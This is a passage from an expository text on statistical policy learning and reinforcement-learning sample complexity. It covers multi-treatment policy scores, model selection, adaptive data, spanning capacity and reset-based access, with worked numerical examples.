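With two options, a policy's score depends only on the estimated effect of one option compared with the other, and the proofs code the options as +1 and −1. This coding doesn't extend directly to a choice among five drugs. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (Zhou, Athey and Wager, 2018) instead gives each patient a doubly robust score for every treatment, and a policy's score for that patient is the score of the treatment it prescribes. Regret again falls as n^(−1/2), even if the errors in the estimated treatment probabilities and outcomes shrink only as n^(−1/4).

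They measure the size of the policy space by the entropy integral

∫ √(ln N_H(ε²)) dε, with ε running from 0 to 1,

where N_H is the covering number in Hamming distance. With several treatments, this distance is the share of patients for whom two policies prescribe different treatments. This is the integral from chaining, rewritten for Hamming distance.

Adding treatments barely enlarges a space of trees. In the earlier cover of depth-two trees, each of the four final groups could receive either of two treatments. Allowing five raises the entropy at a Hamming radius of 0.01 only from 27.7 to 31.4. Having fewer patients per treatment has a larger effect on how much data is needed. Dividing patients equally among five treatments instead of two raises the average squared weight on a policy's outcomes from 2 to 5, so the same precision requires about two and a half times as many patients.

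### Choosing among nested policy spaces

The service may not know whether a richer policy space offers enough improvement to justify the extra data it requires. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2016), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, propose to find the best-scoring policy in each of a sequence of spaces, subtract from its score a penalty that grows with the size of the space, and choose the policy with the highest penalized score.

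Suppose no sample average overstates its policy's value by more than the penalty for that policy's space. The chosen policy's value is then at least its sample average minus its penalty, and the service chose the policy for which this difference is largest. On average, therefore, the service does at least as well as the best policy in space k minus the penalty for k, for whichever k makes this bound largest. This is called an oracle inequality because it nearly matches what someone who knew the best k in advance could guarantee.

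Suppose the best trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.67, and the penalty is the counting bound.

| Depth | Best value | Penalty, 1,000 patients | Value minus penalty | Penalty, 10,000 patients | Value minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

The guarantee is best for depth 1 with 1,000 patients and for depth 2 with 10,000. The service has only sample averages, which approximate the true values, so it tends to choose the same depths.

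This approach also covers some spaces with infinite VC dimension. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan consider scholarships for which the required grade rises with parents' income. If students' grades and family incomes lie along a rising curve, the boundary can pass just above or just below each student, so the space shatters any number of them. No uniform rate is possible without further assumptions. But if no small region of grades and incomes contains many students, a boundary with k steps can approximate any rising boundary while misclassifying a share of students of at most order 1/k. Such step boundaries have VC dimension k. Balancing 1/k against √(k/n) gives k of order n^(1/3) and regret of order n^(−1/3), so halving the regret takes eight times as much data.

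### Data from a policy that adapts

Some hospitals and companies change their treatment probabilities as results come in, giving the more successful option to more people. If they record the probability used for each person, the weighted scores remain correct on average, because each person's expected score, given everything that happened earlier, is still the policy's value. A version of Hoeffding's inequality also holds for such sequences, so a finite list of policies needs no more data than it would with fixed probabilities, as long as the probabilities never fall below q.

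The proof for infinite policy spaces has to change when data are collected adaptively. Its symmetrisation argument swaps observations between two samples, but each patient's outcome now affects the treatment probabilities of everyone after her, so a swap would alter the rest of the data. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) proves upper and lower bounds on regret for this setting.

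A more basic difficulty is that an adaptive system makes some options rare by design, which may serve earlier patients well but leaves poor evidence about those options. Suppose the t-th patient receives the less favoured option with probability p of order t^(−α). The average of 1/p over n patients is then of order n^α, and the error in valuing a policy that prescribes this option is of order n^(−(1−α)/2). With α = ½, halving the error takes 16 times as many patients.

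### Penalising uncertain policies

When some options are rare, a policy that prescribes them can come top because a few patients with large weights did well. Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang, in *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022), reduce this risk by subtracting from each policy's estimated value an allowance U(γ) for its own uncertainty. Suppose every estimate is within U(γ) of the true value, and let γ̂ be the policy with the highest estimate after the deduction. For the best policy γ*, with V̂ denoting estimated values,

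V(γ̂) ≥ V̂(γ̂) − U(γ̂) ≥ V̂(γ*) − U(γ*) ≥ V(γ*) − 2U(γ*).

Regret is therefore at most 2U(γ*), however uncertain the other policies are. For example, suppose treating everyone except frail patients has an estimated value of 0.60, give or take 0.03, and treating everyone has an estimated value of 0.66, give or take 0.20, because few frail patients ever received the drug. Treating everyone has the higher estimate, but subtracting the margins of error leaves it with 0.46, against 0.57 for excluding frail patients. If excluding them is the best policy, regret is at most 0.06.

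It is hard to find allowances that hold for every policy at once without being too large. In their proof, Jin and colleagues measure each policy's error relative to an estimate of that policy's variability. They then apply the union bound to the treatment patterns that the policy space produces on the sample, so the size of the space still matters.

The method requires overlap only for the best policy instead of for every policy. If treating everyone is best, the method guarantees only that regret will not exceed 0.40, and the service may keep withholding a drug that would have helped frail patients. Since nobody knows in advance which policy is best, a sample size that works for every population still requires a lower limit on the treatment probabilities.

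## Is a small policy space enough when decisions come in sequence?

When decisions come in sequence, a small policy space can still require a large sample. Two spaces can both have VC dimension 1, yet the amount of data needed may grow slowly with the number of decisions for one and double with each extra decision for the other. The amount also depends on whether the learner can return to an earlier situation and try something else.

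Suppose the health service treats a chronic illness over H monthly visits. At each visit, a doctor sees the patient's state s, such as her blood pressure and symptoms, and decides whether to give a drug that month. This action affects her reward, which measures how she fares that month, and her state at the next visit. A policy γ assigns an action to every state, and the doctor follows it at every visit. Its payoff on a patient is the sum of her rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number of decisions, H, is the horizon.

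If the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance, the problem is a Markov decision process. Reinforcement learning is the study of learning to act in such a process. When H = 1, the problem reduces to the treatment problem of the earlier sections.

### Reusing runs

The clinic with the laboratory results could score every policy on every past patient. This stops working when treatment spans several visits, because two policies that disagree at the first visit may send the patient into different states. A run (the record of one patient's states, actions and rewards) then provides little information about a policy that would have acted differently. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) point out in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that trying each policy on its own patients would require a sample that grows in proportion to the number of policies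 rather than to its logarithm.

The service could instead toss a coin at every visit and extend the weighted scores from its one-visit trial. For each run, a policy scores 2^H times the payoff if it agrees with all H coin tosses and 0 otherwise, so on average only one run in 2^H matches the policy. With ten visits, a trial of 10,000 patients contains about ten matching runs for any given policy. With 20 visits, it takes about a million patients to get one. Kearns and colleagues prove that random runs are enough even for an infinite policy space, but the sample needed grows linearly with the VC dimension and exponentially with the horizon.

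For some policy spaces, no method can avoid needing this much data. Suppose the policies are all the fixed sequences of 20 actions, with two options at each step, and exactly one sequence cures the patient while the others do nothing. Only one of the 1,048,576 sequences can be tested on each patient, so finding the cure takes about half a million patients on average.

### Trees and fixed random draws

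Runs are easier to reuse with a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state and reward for any state and action the learner chooses. Kearns and colleagues use one to build trajectory trees. They simulate both actions from the starting state, then both from each resulting state, and so on for H visits. Every policy follows one path through the tree, so a single tree gives a payoff for every policy, as a single patient did in the clinic.

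The VC dimension limits how many trees the learner needs. Suppose each policy has a single blood pressure cutoff and treats at every visit where the patient's pressure is at or above it. A tree for ten visits has 1,023 decision points, so m trees have 1,023m. Cutoffs produce at most 1,023m + 1 patterns of actions on these points, and policies with the same pattern earn the same payoffs on all the trees. With 10,000 trees, the counting argument for one-shot problems gives a bound of 0.057 on expected regret, about a third higher than the 0.043 for a single visit. But each ten-visit tree takes 2,046 calls to the simulator, and a 20-visit tree takes about two million.

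*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) gives a more compact way to reuse simulations. Most simulators are programs that draw random numbers, and the learner can fix these numbers in advance. A scenario consists of a starting state and the random numbers for each visit. Within a scenario, a patient's next state depends only on her current state and the action, so the learner can test every policy with the same random numbers. Each policy then has a fixed payoff on each scenario, and the problem has the same form as a one-shot problem with scenarios in place of patients.

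With two actions and a policy space of finite VC dimension, the number of scenarios needed grows only as a power of the horizon H, however complicated the illness is. Kearns and colleagues note that this bound applies to the number of scenarios, each a set of random numbers, and not to the number of simulator calls. The number of calls can still grow exponentially with H, because although scoring one policy on one scenario takes H calls, a search through many policies may explore most of the tree that the scenario represents.

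In practice, a search may need to explore very little of the tree. Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios of 500 steps to teach a simulated rider to cycle to a goal one kilometre away. Their policies used 15 features of the state to set the handlebar torque and the rider's lean. They ran the search ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. The longest ride covered about 1.07 km, while riders trained by an earlier method typically covered about 7 km.

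### Policies composed with themselves

After two visits, a patient's state depends on the action the policy chose in a state that the same policy helped produce. The payoff class therefore consists of policies composed with themselves and with the simulator H times. With two actions, each tree has finitely many decision points, so the VC dimension of the policy space still limits the number of payoff patterns. This argument fails if the action is a dose that can take infinitely many values, because the tree has infinitely many branches at every visit.

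Ng and Jordan show that sample averages can then be wrong even for policies that give everyone the same dose. In their example, restated here, a patient gets better (reward 1) or worse (reward −1) with equal probability, whatever the dose. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1, and dose i makes her worse if the number falls in a set Uᵢ of total length ½. The sets Uᵢ include every such set made of finitely many intervals with rational endpoints. For any finite list of random numbers, some Uᵢ contains none of them, so dose i appears to help everyone. Choosing dose i does no harm because all doses are equally good, but its sample average is wrong by 1. A simulator that made the patient worse whenever the number was at most ½, whatever the dose, would not have this problem.

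One way to control the payoff class is to cover the possible changes at each step and track how the errors grow over later steps. Suppose a small difference between two states can at most double from one visit to the next. If the cover for each step has radius ε₀, Ng and Jordan's bound on the error after H steps is H · 2^H · ε₀. For ten steps and a final error of 0.1, ε₀ must be about 0.00001. The covering numbers also multiply. The distribution of states at the third visit depends on the approximations chosen for the first two, so each combination of earlier centres needs its own cover.

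The entropies of the steps therefore add up. If one step has entropy d · ln(1/ε₀), as in classes of finite pseudo-dimension, the total is of order

H · d · (H · ln 2 + ln(H/ε)),

where ε is the final error. This grows only as the square of the horizon. But if one step has entropy of order 1/ε₀, as Lipschitz functions of one variable do, the bound on the total is about a million for ten steps and more than doubles with each further step. Ng and Jordan's theorem for infinitely many actions accordingly assumes both that the steps are Lipschitz and that they have finite pseudo-dimension.

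Bartlett and Tewari (2006), in *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics*, replace these assumptions with a limit on computation. Each policy has d adjustable numbers. Computing an action, the next state or a reward takes at most τ arithmetic operations and comparisons, once the random numbers have been drawn. Computing the payoff of a whole run then takes at most 6τH operations. A result by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum limits how many patterns such short programs can produce, and it implies that the payoff class has a pseudo-dimension of at most

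4d(6τH + 3).

Sample averages therefore converge uniformly. The number of scenarios needed grows in proportion to dτH, and it also depends on the tolerance and on how heavily the service discounts later rewards. The number of state variables affects the scenario count only through τ. The theorem does not cover the one-parameter sine rules, because no fixed number of arithmetic operations can compute sin(ωx) exactly for every ω.

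### Two small classes that no rule can learn

Bartlett and Tewari prove that, without such assumptions, neither a finite pseudo-dimension nor a finite fat-shattering dimension of the policy space is enough. In their examples, a state is a number between −1 and 1, the reward equals the state, and the action moves the state from s to f(s). The learner knows all this and only has to choose f.

In one example, each function f_T depends on a finite set T of positive states and moves states as follows, where e is a small positive number.

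| Current state | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and in T | 0 | 0 |
| Positive and not in T | Between −e and 0, but below 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | −1 | −1 |

After one step, all these functions agree to within e on every state. Their graphs have narrow spikes at the points of T, but the spikes get lower as T grows, so the total rise and fall stays bounded and the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale. The second step turns these small differences into a difference of 1, which separates T from all other positive states. Since T can be any finite set of positive states, the two-step functions shatter every such set.

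No rule can learn the class. Suppose N positive states are drawn at random and the population is uniform on them. The best policy has all N states in T. A learner that sees n of them must choose a finite set, and the probability that this set contains any of the unseen states is zero. With N = 100n, the chosen policy therefore sends at least 99 per cent of the population to −1. If each reward counts β times as much as the one before it, Bartlett and Tewari's lower bound on expected regret is β²/(1 − β) − 2e, which is about 8.1 for β = 0.9, whatever the sample size.

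Bartlett and Tewari state this lower bound for every learning rule, but it holds only for measurable ones. The task is the same as in the clinic's problem that set theory leaves undecided. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the uncomputable rule from that problem would therefore succeed here too. The lower bound still applies to any method a service could use.

In the other example, the policy class has pseudo-dimension 1. Each finite set T has its own code number. The policy for T moves a positive state x to a negative number whose binary digits alternate between those of x and those of T's code. For example, 0.101 and the code 0.011 combine to give −0.100111. Changing T shifts the results for all positive states by the same amount, so the class cannot shatter two points. At the next step, all policies apply the same function, which separates the digits to recover x and T, then moves the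 state to 1 if x is in T and to 0 otherwise.

These examples are consistent with the entropy growth condition, because their payoff classes fail it even though their policy spaces look small. The one-shot theory still applies to sequences of decisions if we have a simulator with fixed random numbers and measure the payoff class on whole scenarios. But when there are infinitely many actions, a policy space with a small dimension no longer guarantees a small payoff class.

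### Spanning capacity

With finitely many actions and a fixed horizon, trajectory trees make every policy space of finite VC dimension learnable. The remaining question is how fast the amount of data needed grows with the horizon. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) answer it in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* with a quantity they call spanning capacity, written S here.

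In an environment without randomness, each policy follows a single path. For each visit, we can count the different state-action pairs that at least one policy in Γ reaches. The spanning capacity is the largest such count over all visits and all environments without randomness. It depends only on the policy space, the possible states and actions, and the horizon.

Suppose each policy treats in exactly one state. There may be millions of states and hence millions of policies, but the capacity is small. In any environment without randomness, a policy follows the path of a patient who never gets the drug, but may leave it once, at the visit where the state it treats comes up. It can leave at any of the H visits or not at all, so the policies reach at most H + 1 pairs at any visit. For 20 visits, S = 21.

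The space of all policies has a capacity of 2^H if there are enough states, because each sequence of actions can lead to its own state. But a much smaller space can have the same capacity. Consider the blood-pressure cutoffs again, with readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in an environment where the first reading is ½. If the doctor treats, the next reading is ¼, and otherwise it is ¾. Each later reading halves the interval that still contains the cutoff. A policy's path is therefore a binary search for its cutoff, and each of the 2^H action sequences occurs under some cutoff. For 20 visits, S = 1,048,576.

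The cutoffs and the policies with one special state both have VC dimension 1, so VC dimension cannot explain the difference in the amount of data they need. An example shows that this difference is real. If a single final pair of the binary search has a reward of 1 and all other pairs have 0, only cutoffs in one narrow interval collect the reward, and a learner has to try the pairs one by one to find it.

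Jia and colleagues prove that with a generative model, the number of calls needed for tolerance c and confidence κ is at least of order

(S/c²) · ln(1/(1 − κ))

and at most of order

(H · S/c²) · ln(K/(1 − κ)),

where K is the number of policies. The upper bound comes from trajectory trees that leave out every branch no policy would take, so that each tree has at most H · S pairs. The 1/c² and the logarithm of K are the same as for a finite list in a one-shot problem. The factor S is new, and it is at most the number of actions when H = 1.

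Suppose there are 20 visits and a million possible states at each, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.95. Ignoring constants, about 3.3 million calls are enough for the policies with one special state, while the cutoffs need at least 1.3 billion. For infinite policy spaces, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) replaces ln K with a bound based on the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions.

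### Learning from ordinary runs

The service has no simulator for real patients. It can choose a policy, follow it from the first visit to the last and record what happens, but it cannot take a patient back to her third visit and try the other action. Learning from such runs is called online reinforcement learning. If transitions are deterministic, the service can return to any state by repeating the actions that led there, so spanning capacity still determines how much data is needed, up to the same factors. Spanning capacity no longer determines this when transitions are random.

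For every whole number ℓ from 2 to H, Jia and colleagues construct a policy space with a capacity of at most order H^(4ℓ+2). Learning it to a small enough tolerance c takes at least on the order of 1/c^ℓ or 2^(H/3) runs, whichever is smaller. With ℓ = 10, halving the tolerance can multiply this lower bound by 1,024, instead of the usual four. Since ℓ can be as large as we like if the horizon is long enough, no fixed polynomial in S, H and 1/c gives enough runs for every policy space.

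The construction resembles a huge collection of combination locks. There are 2^(2H) types of patient, and a small share of them, of order c, respond to treatment. A patient of a responsive type has a 75 per cent chance of recovery if the doctor takes the right action at every visit. After a single wrong action, her chance falls to 50 per cent, the same as for all other types. Nobody can tell from her observed states whether she is of a responsive type or whether the doctor has made a mistake. The service almost never sees the same type twice, so it cannot try different actions on one type and compare the results. With a simulator, it could try the same type as many times as it liked.

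The policies in this space also disagree about so many states that runs of one policy are rarely useful for judging another. Jia and colleagues therefore add a condition that limits this disagreement, the *sunflower property*. It requires a core of m policies and, for each policy γ in Γ, at most D exceptional states. Whenever γ could produce some stretch of a run, either a core policy could also produce that stretch, or the stretch must include one of γ's exceptional states somewhere after its first state.

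The policies with one special state have this property with no exceptional states. Every run of such a policy contains at most one treatment. The core consists of "never treat" and, for each visit, "treat everyone only at this visit", which makes H + 1 policies. If the service assigns patients to core policies at random, each patient has a 1 in H + 1 chance of getting the actions that a given policy prescribes. For 20 visits, that is one patient in 21, compared with about one in a million when coin tosses choose every action.

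Other spaces need exceptional states. Suppose there is one special state at each visit, policies may treat or not in these H states, and they never treat elsewhere. This gives 2^H policies, but the same core works if the H special states count as exceptional. If a policy rarely leads to a particular exceptional state, the learner can ignore runs through that state with little error. If it often does, the learner follows a policy that brings patients there and then switches to a random core policy. Jia and colleagues' algorithm, POPLER, does this for all policies at once, using a number of runs of order

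m² · (1/c² + H · D⁶ · S/c⁴) · ln(K/(1 − κ)),

up to logarithmic factors. A small spanning capacity keeps down the number of exceptional states that any policy reaches often. Neither a small capacity nor the sunflower property is enough alone. Whether the sunflower property is necessary when the capacity is small remained an open question, and Li's thesis still lists the cost of learning from ordinary runs as an open problem.

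### Other forms of access

Several forms of access fall between ordinary runs and a full generative model. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) compare them in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, for learners that have only a policy space and no model of how states change. The table combines their results with those of Jia and colleagues.

| Form of access | Where a run can start | Data needed |
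|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | The usual starting state | Sometimes more than any fixed polynomial in S, H and 1/c |
| Local simulator | The usual starting state or any state already seen | Of order S/c², up to factors of H and ln K |
| Generative model | Any state | Of order S/c², up to factors of H and ln K |
| Exploratory resets | The usual starting state or a random state from a given broad distribution | Exponential in H for some problems |
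| Hybrid resets | Any start allowed by a local simulator or exploratory resets | Polynomial in H if a few hidden states govern the process and the resets cover it well |

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment, and a real illness may be much simpler. Coverability is a natural measure of that simplicity. An environment has coverability C if, for each visit, there is some distribution over states such that no policy in Γ reaches any state with more than C times the probability that the distribution assigns to it. Jia and colleagues prove that the spanning capacity is the largest coverability any environment can have, and they asked whether a learner could take advantage of lower coverability.

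Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a small policy space and low coverability are not enough for efficient learning, even with a generative model. In their example, the coverability is 2, but learning takes a number of calls exponential in H. Each visit after the first has about 2^H states on the path to recovery and 2^(2H) states off it, and nothing visible distinguishes them. Some distribution gives proper weight to the states on the path, but a learner that queries states at random almost always picks one off it.

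Exploratory resets give the learner such a distribution. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that this isn't enough either when the policy space may leave out the best possible policy. In their example, a reset draws a good state with probability ¼, a decoy with probability ¼ and a bad state with probability ½. The right sequence of actions always earns 1 from a good state and 0 from a decoy. Changing only the last action reverses these rewards. From a bad state, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the actions. Every sequence of actions therefore earns 1 with probability ½ after a reset, so the learner can't tell from the rewards which sequence is right.

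A local simulator breaks this symmetry because the learner can return to the same final state and try both actions repeatedly, which gives different results for good states and decoys. This is why hybrid resets succeed where exploratory resets and local simulators each fail. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm for hybrid resets uses sampled states to build a small artificial process in which every policy has nearly the same value as in the real process. It then picks the best policy in the artificial process.

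*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026), whose results were obtained using the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro, shows that when exploratory resets are available, the benefit of knowing that the policy space contains the best possible policy depends on how well the resets cover the states. If the only guarantee is that no policy, inside or outside the policy space, reaches a state more than C times as often as the resets do, the required sample size can still be exponential in H, even with C = 4.

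A stronger guarantee is that no action, taken in any state, makes any next state more than C times as likely as it is under the resets. An older method, policy search by dynamic programming, uses resets to learn the action for the last visit first and then works backwards. Its errors can grow by a factor of C at every visit. Li's 2026 paper divides the visits into blocks of length L and learns each block as a whole from random actions. Only one run in 2^L matches a given policy throughout a block, but errors grow only at the H/L − 1 boundaries between blocks.

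Offsetting this growth requires a sample larger by a factor of C² for each boundary, so the combined factor is 2^L · C^(2(H/L − 1)). Blocks of length √H balance its two parts. For 100 visits and C = 2, the combined factor is 2^28, or about 270 million, before the usual factors for tolerance and confidence. Matching random actions over all 100 visits would require a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Li also proves that some problems with this stronger coverage need a sample exponential in √H, so no method can handle all such problems with a sample polynomial in the horizon.
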